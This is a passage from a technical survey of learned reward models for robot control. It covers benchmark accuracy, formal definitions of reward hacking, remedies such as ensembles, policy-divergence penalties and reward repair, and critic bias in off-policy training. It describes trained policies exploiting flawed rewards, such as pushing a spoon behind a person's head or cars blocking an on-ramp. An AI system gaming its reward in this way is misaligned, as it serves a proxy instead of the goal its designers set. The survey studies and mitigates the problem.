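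The wording of the instruction can cause errors just as large. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 recordings from RoboRewardBench and wrote 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. They counted a contradiction whenever a model gave a recording a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another wording of the same task. In one case, a model gave the same attempt a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

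| Model | Error | Contradictions, synonyms only | Contradictions, action reworded as goal or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.26 | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.04 | 15% | 30% |

The errors in the table are for synonyms. Gemini 3 Flash is more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average but gives contradictory grades far more often. The error measure partly hides this because Jeung and colleagues average the grades over all wordings before comparing them with the correct one, so grades of 1 and 5 for an attempt worth 3 count as no error. Among models with similar error, those with fewer contradictions picked better attempts when choosing the best of several.

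Mean absolute error also penalizes differences that don't affect behaviour, such as a doubled reward. The EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares two reward functions while ignoring such differences. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

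Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If $R$ contains a bonus of the form $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, which leaves the best policy unchanged, the expectation contains the same bonus with the opposite sign and the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, and from it the distance:

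$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or in such bonuses, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. Correlation is also more sensitive to a single large mistake. Applying only the second formula to the ten grades above gives 0.15 for the first model and 0.30 for the second.

EPIC requires the true reward of every sampled transition, which can be computed in a simulator but not from a video of a kitchen. Drawing states independently also produces physically impossible transitions, such as a robot standing in one frame and lying flat on the floor in the next, and a network's output for these is arbitrary. The distance is an average, so it also depends on which transitions are sampled.

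### Ranking attempts and tracking progress

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, measured accuracy mainly by how well a model ranked attempts at the same task. Their test set has 976 recordings of five robots and human hands from three universities, and none of the models had trained on it. For each task, they used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the order of a model's final scores with the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64 in their table (0.66 in their text), compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B.

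RoboReward 8B thus ranks attempts slightly worse than the smaller RoboReward model, although its error on RoboRewardBench is much lower. Part of Robometer's lead comes from its training data, since it scored 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's dataset instead of their own.

A second common measure, value-order correlation, checks whether the score rises steadily over time in successful recordings. A score that only counted frames would do perfectly on it, and it hardly detects the most important weakness, which is giving high scores to failed attempts. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer with progress labels alone, then added comparisons between attempts, then added failed attempts. Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.31 to 0.54 to 0.64, while value-order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from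 0.08 to 0.32 on a scale of 0 to 1, so even the best version gives many failures a substantial reward.

Wu and colleagues tested their progress model against labels based on time, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduced the model's mean absolute error from 0.378 to 0.302 and raised the share of exactly correct answers from 13.1% to 13.9%. Always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.273, if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames are. The model still improved a simulated arm's policy, perhaps because it usually scored better states above worse ones.

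### From accuracy to a trained policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether reward models with lower error lead to better policies in Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and trained policies with each version on three tasks. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83. Most of these versions came from one training run, and the early ones were probably worse in every respect. The result is evidence that a very inaccurate reward model leads to poor policies. It is much weaker evidence that comparing errors helps one choose between two finished models when those errors differ by only a few hundredths.

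They then trained a policy on a real WidowX arm with three different rewards. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the two models gave grades from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, and 10 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate between about 30% and 70%. If human rewards and RoboReward were equally good for the monkey task, a gap as large as the one between 75% and 50% would still occur about one time in five. The drawer result, 90% against 80%, is even less conclusive, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take around 200 trials per condition. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is better supported, since chance alone would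 produce gaps as large as those observed about 1% of the time on the monkey task and 5% on the drawer.

More trials would better measure how well one trained policy works, but a second training run with the same reward might produce a different success rate. Training was also short, at 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length episodes, which gives a policy few chances to encounter a reward model's mistakes.

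Liang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a Franka arm, also with 20 trials. Training with Robometer raised the success rate for putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, placing corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. The same score was also used to detect when an attempt was finished, so this mistake ended the attempt early and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

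### Newer models on genuine failures

The general-purpose models in RoboRewardBench date from 2025, so their scores don't show what current ones can do. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the one behind Robometer, tested 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test set has 1,117 videos of learned policies running on three single-arm and two dual-arm robots. All the failures happened naturally, and annotators marked each moment when part of the task was completed or undone.

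Current models are fairly good at judging finished attempts. When GPT-6.1 Sol and two other evaluators scored several attempts at one task, each gave its highest score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice would be right in fewer than half. Robometer and RoboReward were also useful as filters, because the top tenth of attempts by their scores contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth.

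Scoring an attempt in progress is harder. Liang, Lin and colleagues checked once per second whether a model's score moved in the same direction as the actual state of the task.

| Model | Rises detected | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole sequence | 60% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given pairs of frames | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 85% | 24% | 70% |
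| Gemini 3.8 Flash, whole sequence | 72% | 20% | 69% |
| Robometer 4B | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 26% | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to track changes in progress, and its output stayed the same in about three quarters of the cases where the task state changed. Other specialised models detect more falls in progress but also raise many false alarms. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), which compares pairs of states, caught 52% of the falls, but 84% of the falls it reported were false. A reward function that rewards every rise in progress but misses most falls would reward a robot again each time it picked up a cup it had dropped.

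General-purpose models detect a dropped object much better than an object placed in the wrong spot. A misplaced object looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the camera did not show the relevant part of the scene, and most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task. Additional cameras improved the models that have a separate input for each camera.

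### The shortage of failed attempts

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models score robots too generously because they are trained on too few real failures. They compared human rankings of RoboArena attempts with those of three models: ReWiND, which is trained on successful videos and altered copies of them; GVL, which prompts GPT-5 without further training; and Robo-Dopamine. The models matched the human order for 72–77% of pairs on picking and placing, but for 52–62% on tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, where guessing gives 50%. In one recording on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid without touching a bowl. When the lid hit the bowl, all three models' scores kept rising.

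The scoring method used by Tian and colleagues may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. It adds up the rewards of all the frames in an attempt, so an attempt that progresses quickly but ends in a spill can earn a higher total than a slow success, even if the last frame gets the right score.

They then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of typical mistakes helped little or not at all. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but not on the hardest ones. For tool use and pouring, accuracy rose by about 10% only when the examples also included a reward for each frame of the failed attempt. All the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains might be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

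Failures are scarce because robots have to produce them in real time and can break things while doing so. Laboratories also filter out bad demonstrations, since the most common way of training robot policies is to imitate good ones. RoboMIND, one of the collections that does include failures, has about 5,000 real ones annotated with their causes. Artificial failures are easy to produce, but they differ from real ones in ways a model can detect. For example, a video played backwards shows a cup rising smoothly out of the sink into the gripper, whereas a dropped cup falls and bounces.

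Cameras can't record contact forces or a loosening grip, but Tian and colleagues argue that this isn't the main problem, because people recognise the resulting failures from the same videos. Another proposal is to have models estimate their own uncertainty, but nobody can measure how often a model mistakes a failure for a success without failed attempts in the data.

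## What happens when a controller optimises a learned reward

Training a policy on a learned reward favours behaviour that scores highly, but a high score can come from good behaviour or from a mistake in the reward model. Training therefore exposes mistakes that a test on a fixed set of recordings would rarely reveal. Most experiments on this problem use simulated arms and runners with few joints, or tasks without a robot. The evidence from humanoids is about hand-written rewards rather than learned ones.

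### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an engineer has several equally good policies and a reward model that scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy with the highest score probably has a positive error, because its error is the only reason it came first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for managers who rank projects by estimated value. In its simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, but the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

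Errors of this kind lead to disappointment but not necessarily to a bad choice. If the true values of the 1,000 candidates also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the winning policy's score is about 4.6 above the average, while its true value is about 2.3 above the average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction revised some of their figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values become more spread out.

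Rare, large errors do more damage, and the damage grows with more search. Suppose a reward model scores 999 policies in 1,000 correctly, but the remaining one is useless and scores higher than any good policy. An engineer who takes the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will pick a useless policy about 1% of the time. With the same reward model, this rises to 63% for 1,000 candidates and 99% for 5,000.

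PPO and soft actor-critic change one policy in small steps rather than drawing independent candidates, and similar policies share most of their errors. Random noise in the reward also tends to cancel over an episode. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the average error per step has a standard deviation of 0.03. A consistent error about one type of movement does not cancel, because the policy can repeat that movement at every step. The figures for independent errors therefore show why optimisation inflates scores, but they can't be used to predict by how much for a particular robot.

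### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a reward model has an error of 10 on 0.1% of its data and zero on the rest. Its average error is 0.01 on the data, but 10 on a policy that produces only the behaviour in that 0.1%.

The general rule compares how often a state and action occur in the data, $\mu_D(s,a)$, with how often they occur under the policy, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$:

$$\text{error on the policy} \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)} \times \text{average error on the data}$$

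In the example, the ratio is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. The designers mainly care about regret, the true reward they lose by using the trained policy instead of the best one. If training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, the regret is at most the learned reward's error on that policy plus its error on the best policy. A low average error therefore limits regret only if the data contains enough of what both policies do.

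More joints can make this condition much harder to meet. Suppose that in the recordings each joint is near the end of its range 10% of the time, independently of the others. Then all six joints of an arm are near the ends of their ranges at once in one step out of a million. For the 29 joints of a G1 humanoid, this happens in one step out of $10^{29}$, so no recording will contain such a step and the ratio has no useful limit. Real joints don't move independently, but a policy can still find combinations that nobody recorded.

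This argument only shows that a bad policy is possible. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that bad policies do occur in three simulated robot-arm tasks. They recorded an expert policy with different amounts of noise added to its actions, and used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between recordings. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons, used the reward model to train a policy, and scored that policy by the true reward.

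| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Policy training did find behaviour that scored highly on the learned reward. In the reaching task, the policy trained on that reward scored 45.0 on it, compared with only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

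In the feeding task, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in almost all recordings. Moving it forwards nearly always brought it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward forward position rather than closeness to the mouth. The trained policy pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the trained policy folded the arm and then spun it fast. The reward model gave this behaviour a very high score, although it had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below successful ones. Joint velocities play no part in the true reward for reaching, and policies improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant inputs from the reward model.

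*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem for language models. It treats a learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that correlated with it in the training data. Optimisation favours increases in either part, and true quality can fall even if the reward predicted preferences well before optimisation.

Tien and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on validation data was not strongly related to the resulting policy's performance. Higher accuracy sometimes came with a worse policy, and some models with over 99% accuracy failed. The correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found for RoboReward does not contradict this. A poor score on recordings is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score does not show how the model behaves outside those recordings.

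### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

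Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the learned reward and $J_2$ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ increases $J_1$ but decreases $J_2$, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms, each with a true value of 1. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises this reward while lowering the true one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it is higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much.

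When policies can include random choices, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The simplest version of their argument mixes two policies. Suppose the two rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy, and both are rescaled so that the best returns 10 and the worst 0. A third policy returns 6 under the learned reward and 4 under the true one. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each episode, following the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, averages 5 under both rewards. Switching from this mixture to the third policy raises the learned return from 5 to 6 and lowers the true return from 5 to 4. A suitable mixture exists whenever the two rescaled rewards give some policy different returns.

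Most controllers choose each action from the current state alone, so their choices don't depend on a coin toss at the start of the episode. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these policies with a different proof. The result also holds if the set contains only policies that are nearly optimal under one of the rewards, or only policies that almost always take the same action in the same state.

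Almost every learned reward is hackable, because it orders some pair of policies incorrectly. But training may not find the harmful change, and the change may be small. The learned reward would still be hackable if the third policy returned 4.999 under the true reward instead of 4. The definition also counts policies with a high true reward and a low learned one, which training would seldom reach. For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable reward that differs from the true one, but a reward model may not learn it. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which a robot with continuous commands doesn't have.

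Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that is easier to apply. It requires the learned reward to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, such as the robot's policy before training. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the learned reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Training the real WidowX arm on grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was inefficient, but it did not lead to reward hacking by this definition, because the arm's success rate rose on both tasks.

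### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. That policy learned from a series of reward models, each updated with data on what the policy was doing at the time. The final reward model may be accurate for skilled behaviour but wrong about behaviour the policy abandoned long ago. McKinney and colleagues checked for this with a relearning test, in which they froze the final reward model, used it to train a new policy from random initial weights, and scored that policy by the true reward.

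McKinney and colleagues trained both policies with soft actor-critic on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six motors. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each of the ten rewards, which gave 50 relearning runs per setting.

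Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained on the learned rewards performed worse. A researcher who evaluated only the first policy would therefore have chosen the setting whose rewards were worst for reuse.

Based on the recordings, McKinney and colleagues suggest that longer training increased relearning failures because it left the reward model with few examples of poor movement. After 8 million steps, almost all the segments in the comparisons showed fast running, while in the 1-million-step setting they ranged from poor movement to good. A new policy starts by flailing, so it needs a reward that distinguishes slightly better flailing from slightly worse. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the effect doesn't appear everywhere, since longer training did not significantly increase relearning failures in the small two-room world.

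The true reward in HalfCheetah is essentially a linear function of the reward network's inputs, so the failures can't be due to the reward being too complicated to represent. The labels were simulated, so confused raters weren't the cause either. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier found relearning failures in Atari games. Relearning might fail more or less often for a simulated body with dozens of motors than it does in HalfCheetah or Atari.

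These failures don't matter to a team that needs one controller for one robot, because it can keep the first policy and discard the reward. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend, on theoretical grounds, using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before deployment. The failures matter if the team later changes the algorithm, fits a different hand, or publishes the reward model for others. RoboReward and Robometer are frozen models meant for training new policies, so every use of them is a kind of relearning test. In the real-arm experiments with these models, however, the policies could already complete some attempts before training, which is easier than starting from random movement.

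### Hand-written rewards and a change of algorithm

The reward formulas for humanoids can fail in a similar way. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (*FastTD3*, 2025) trained a simulated G1 to walk with a fast off-policy algorithm of the same name. They started with a reward that other engineers had tuned for PPO. It produced a natural walk with PPO, but with FastTD3 it led to a gait with abrupt arm movements that they considered unfit for a real robot.

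Seo and colleagues then strengthened the penalty terms until FastTD3 learned a smooth gait. PPO trained on the new reward learned slowly, and the resulting robot walked too slowly to be useful. If FastTD3 were simply a stronger optimiser that exposed flaws in the original reward, a reward that fixed those flaws should also have worked for PPO. Seo and colleagues conclude only that different algorithms may need different rewards, and that episode return may not measure whether a gait is usable. They judged the gaits by appearance, not by a numerical measure of smoothness.

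A possible reason is that engineers stop adjusting a reward once the robot moves well, so they have tested it only on movements that their algorithm tends to produce. An abrupt arm swing needs no large penalty if PPO never produces one. Kim and colleagues used separate reward weights for their two G1 controllers, with each set suited to one algorithm, which fits this explanation.

Earlier research did find cases in which more capable agents exploited a reward more. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues, in a 2022 study, built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. According to McKinney and colleagues, one of that study's main findings was that a larger policy network could raise the flawed reward while lowering the true one. Both rewards can rise for a time before the true reward suddenly collapses. Skalse and colleagues also mention a HalfCheetah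 that learned to cartwheel in a 2021 study and outperformed earlier controllers by so much that it broke the simulator. These results predate current humanoid training methods. They show that extra capability can be harmful, but they don't show that it usually is.

Even a correct formula can give the wrong reward if its inputs are wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a four-legged robot whose hard footfalls saturate its accelerometers. The faulty readings overstate its speed, and because the reward rises with measured speed, training encourages harder footfalls. An ordinary off-policy algorithm achieved a lower true return when trained with this error than without it. The sensor fault was built into the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how often real sensors cause this problem.

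### Averaging several reward models

Averaging several reward models should reduce the error if the models make different mistakes. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. The highest score among 1,000 equally good policies is then about 1.4 too high, compared with 3.2 for a single model.

McKinney and colleagues tested this in the two-room world. They trained each of five networks on a random resample of the comparisons, then rescaled the outputs to a common scale and averaged them to get the reward. With one network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost no true reward. With five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The first policies were equally good with one network or five, so the usual test would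 have shown no benefit from the extra networks.

One extreme score can still distort a mean. Suppose five networks score a lunge at 9, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and all score a moderate step at 2.7. The lunge has the higher mean, 3.0. A pessimistic score subtracts a measure of disagreement from the mean, such as the standard deviation, which is 3.0 for the lunge and zero for the step. The lunge then scores about 0 and the step 2.7.

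This is close to the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose for managers in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. They combine each estimate with a prior expectation, so that less reliable estimates move further towards that expectation. If all estimates have the same prior and are equally unreliable, they shrink by the same proportion and the same candidate still ranks first. The method changes the choice only if the decision-maker knows which estimates are less reliable. For a reward model, disagreement between networks is one way to estimate this reliability.

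Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same mistake. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, almost every recording approached the mouth from the front, so five networks would probably all learn to reward forward movement. If half the variance of each network's error is common to all of them, averaging even an infinite number of networks leaves the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies overrated by 2.3. Pessimism also lowers the score of anything unfamiliar, including a better way of walking than the recordings contain. McKinney and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of averaging in a world with two rooms. The benefit may be smaller for a body with many joints, where far more behaviour is unfamiliar and the networks' errors on it may differ or coincide.

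### Keeping the policy near known behaviour

Another remedy limits the policy instead of changing the reward. If a learned reward is accurate for what a base policy does, the algorithm can add a penalty for moving away from that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be. They write $\pi_b$ for the base policy, $R$ for the true reward, $\hat{R}$ for the learned one and $J$ for a policy's average discounted reward per step. The correlation between the two rewards on the base policy's behaviour is $r$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward on that behaviour. Their theorem is

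$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_b,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward. The first term on the right is the improvement in learned reward, which the algorithm can measure. The second term uses the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows quickly if the new policy often does things that the base policy did rarely. It equals the average of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_b}$ over the new policy's states and actions, minus 1.

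In the earlier example, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on the base policy's behaviour, and the learned reward equals it except on a random 0.1% of that behaviour, where it is 10 too high. The correlation is still 0.95. A policy that does only the misjudged behaviour has a divergence of 1,000 − 1 = 999. Its learned reward rises by 9.5 standard deviations, and the penalty term is also 9.5. The theorem's lower bound on the improvement in true reward is therefore zero, which matches the actual improvement.

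Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator and a simulated diabetes patient, all from a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues. In each, a hand-written reward leaves out something important. The traffic reward, for example, is average vehicle speed. Self-driving cars can raise it by blocking an on-ramp, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely but stops the drivers on the ramp from ever joining it. The table gives the true reward, where less negative numbers are better.

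| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on differences in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in all three tasks. A penalty on actions alone compares what two policies would do in the same state, and small differences between their actions can add up over many steps. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step acts almost identically, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A humanoid that leans slightly further forward at every step could fall for the same reason.

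The penalty on states is harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, as in GAIL, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and estimate the divergence from its output. This adds another network that can be wrong. They also report each method's results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. Designers without a true reward would have to estimate the correlation $r$ from human grades and set the strength from that, or guess. The penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of strengths, so guessing its strength is less risky.

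The largest limitation is that the method depends on a useful base policy. In the pandemic task, the penalty on states and actions achieved only about 11% of the improvement that the true reward made possible. The theorem gives no guarantee for behaviour that the base policy never shows. Unlike an arm that has learned from demonstrations, a humanoid that starts from random movements has no useful base policy, and a penalty that kept it near those movements would stop it from learning to stand.

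### Fresh labels and repaired rewards

The remaining approach is to correct the reward while the policy trains. The comparison loop of Christiano and colleagues does this, because each new round of comparisons can include movements that the reward model overrates. The first policies trained by McKinney and colleagues reached high true returns this way.

New labels can also make training unstable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested several methods that collect new comparisons in every round, including one that uses an ensemble to choose them. On several tasks, the policies alternately improved and worsened, or deteriorated as comparisons accumulated. A small correction to the reward can change which behaviour scores highest, and the policy may then exploit another error in the reward that no label has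 corrected yet.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start instead from a reward that a person wrote by hand, and train a network $g$ to correct it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Each round trains a policy on the current reward and compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, which can be a simple heuristic. The correction is then trained on all the comparisons so far, using a loss that adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry term. One penalty keeps the correction near zero for episodes that the original reward ranked correctly, and the other does the same for the better episode when the original ranking was wrong.

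Suppose the hand-written reward gives a lunge a return of 3 and a moderate step 2.71, but the rater prefers the step. The correction can reduce the loss by raising the step's score or lowering the lunge's. The second penalty favours lowering the lunge's score, on the assumption that hand-written rewards mostly fail by scoring bad behaviour too highly. Without the two penalties, the corrected reward overrated poor actions by the reference policy because that policy's episodes had won their comparisons. Both penalties weaken over the rounds so that later data can override the assumption.

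The tests used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and a small grid world, with simulated labels and three runs per method. The repair method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, including PPO with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, which had trouble here because the reference policies were weaker. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. It also did well on the glucose task, where the hand-written reward is not generally too generous, since it penalizes some treatments for their cost even though they are good for the patient.

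The repaired rewards passed a relearning test at the original training length, reliably training new policies with different random seeds. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept optimising these rewards with PPO beyond that length, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the glucose policy eventually deteriorated. A reward can therefore pass the test at one training length and fail at a longer one, so a claim that a reward is safe to reuse should state how long the new policies were trained.

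Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free labels and comparisons of every episode that either policy can produce, which is impossible for a physical robot. Their experiments compare whole episodes, so a human rater would have a lot to read: a glucose episode has 5,760 steps. The glucose controller issues one command per step, and the traffic controller issues ten. The method would be practical for a humanoid in that engineers already have a hand-written reward to repair, but the robot's many joints would give the policy more ways to find errors in the reward between rounds of labels.

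## How value networks are trained and why their errors grow

A controller can learn bad behaviour even with a correct reward if its critic predicts the wrong returns. Most research on critics uses simulated bodies and hand-written rewards, so researchers can measure the critic's error directly by comparing its predictions with the actual returns in the simulator.

### One update of the critic

Soft actor-critic, the method on which Kim and colleagues built their G1 controller, alternates the critic and actor updates described earlier but keeps a second copy of the critic, called the target network $\bar{Q}$. For a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, this copy supplies the prediction in the critic's target:

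$$y = r + \gamma \bar{Q}(s',a')$$

The current policy chooses $a'$, because the action the robot actually took in $s'$ may have come from a much older policy. If the robot fell and the episode ended, the target is just $r$. The critic's gradient step treats $y$ as a fixed number. The target network's weights $\bar{\phi}$ then move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic's weights $\phi$:

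$$\bar{\phi} \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\bar{\phi}$$

Soft actor-critic also includes its bonus for randomness in the critic's target and in the score that the actor maximises.

On the G1, $s$ and $s'$ are only 0.02 seconds apart and nearly identical, so raising the critic's prediction for one raises its prediction for the other. Without a separate target network, each update towards the target would also move the target. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, set $\tau$ to 0.005. At that rate, the target network needs about 138 updates to close half the gap to a fixed critic. This delay makes training steadier, but the targets are always somewhat out of date.

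### How a small bias becomes a large one

Suppose every target is too high by a constant $b$. The critic then learns the values it would learn if every reward were $b$ higher, so each prediction is too high by

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

If each training target adds an error of $b$, the critic's prediction ends up too high by $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100b$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and about $33b$ for 0.97. For example, a robot that earns a reward of 2 at every step and never falls has a true value of 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If each target adds an error of 0.02, or 0.01% of that value, the critic's prediction ends up too high by 2, or 1%.

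The bias builds up over time. If the critic fits its targets exactly in each round and then computes new ones, the error is $b$ after the first round, $63b$ after 100 and $87b$ after 200, so a short test early in training could miss most of it.

A bias that is equal for all actions doesn't change which action ranks highest. But if a fall ends the episode, the bias acts much like a constant added to every reward. Overestimation makes staying upright look better than it is, and underestimation makes falling look relatively better.

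An error in the value of one state also spreads to the states that lead to it. If the critic overrates one posture by 10 and the policy reliably reaches that posture, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the critic learns to overrate the state one second earlier (50 steps at 50 Hz) by about 6.

### When training can diverge

Errors can grow without limit when training combines bootstrapping, a network that generalises between states, and off-policy data. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. The problem can occur even with a critic that has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ in one state and $2w$ in the next. In this example, all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero.

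If $w$ starts at 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target for the first state is 1.98. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.098. This also raises the prediction for the second state, which raises the next target. After 50 updates on the first state, $w$ is about 107.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this:

- On-policy data would include the second state as often as the first. If the episode ends there with no reward, each update on the second state multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth.
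- A table with a separate entry for each state would leave the second prediction alone when the first one changed.
- A target based on the observed return, which is zero, would pull $w$ down.

A slow target network doesn't remove the problem. If the target network stays at $w = 1$, the critic's $w$ settles at 1.98. Once the target network also reaches 1.98, the critic's $w$ rises to 3.92.

PPO mostly avoids this kind of divergence because it trains on fresh data. Soft actor-critic meets all three conditions, but it seldom diverges as completely as this example, partly because its buffer also contains recent steps from the current policy.

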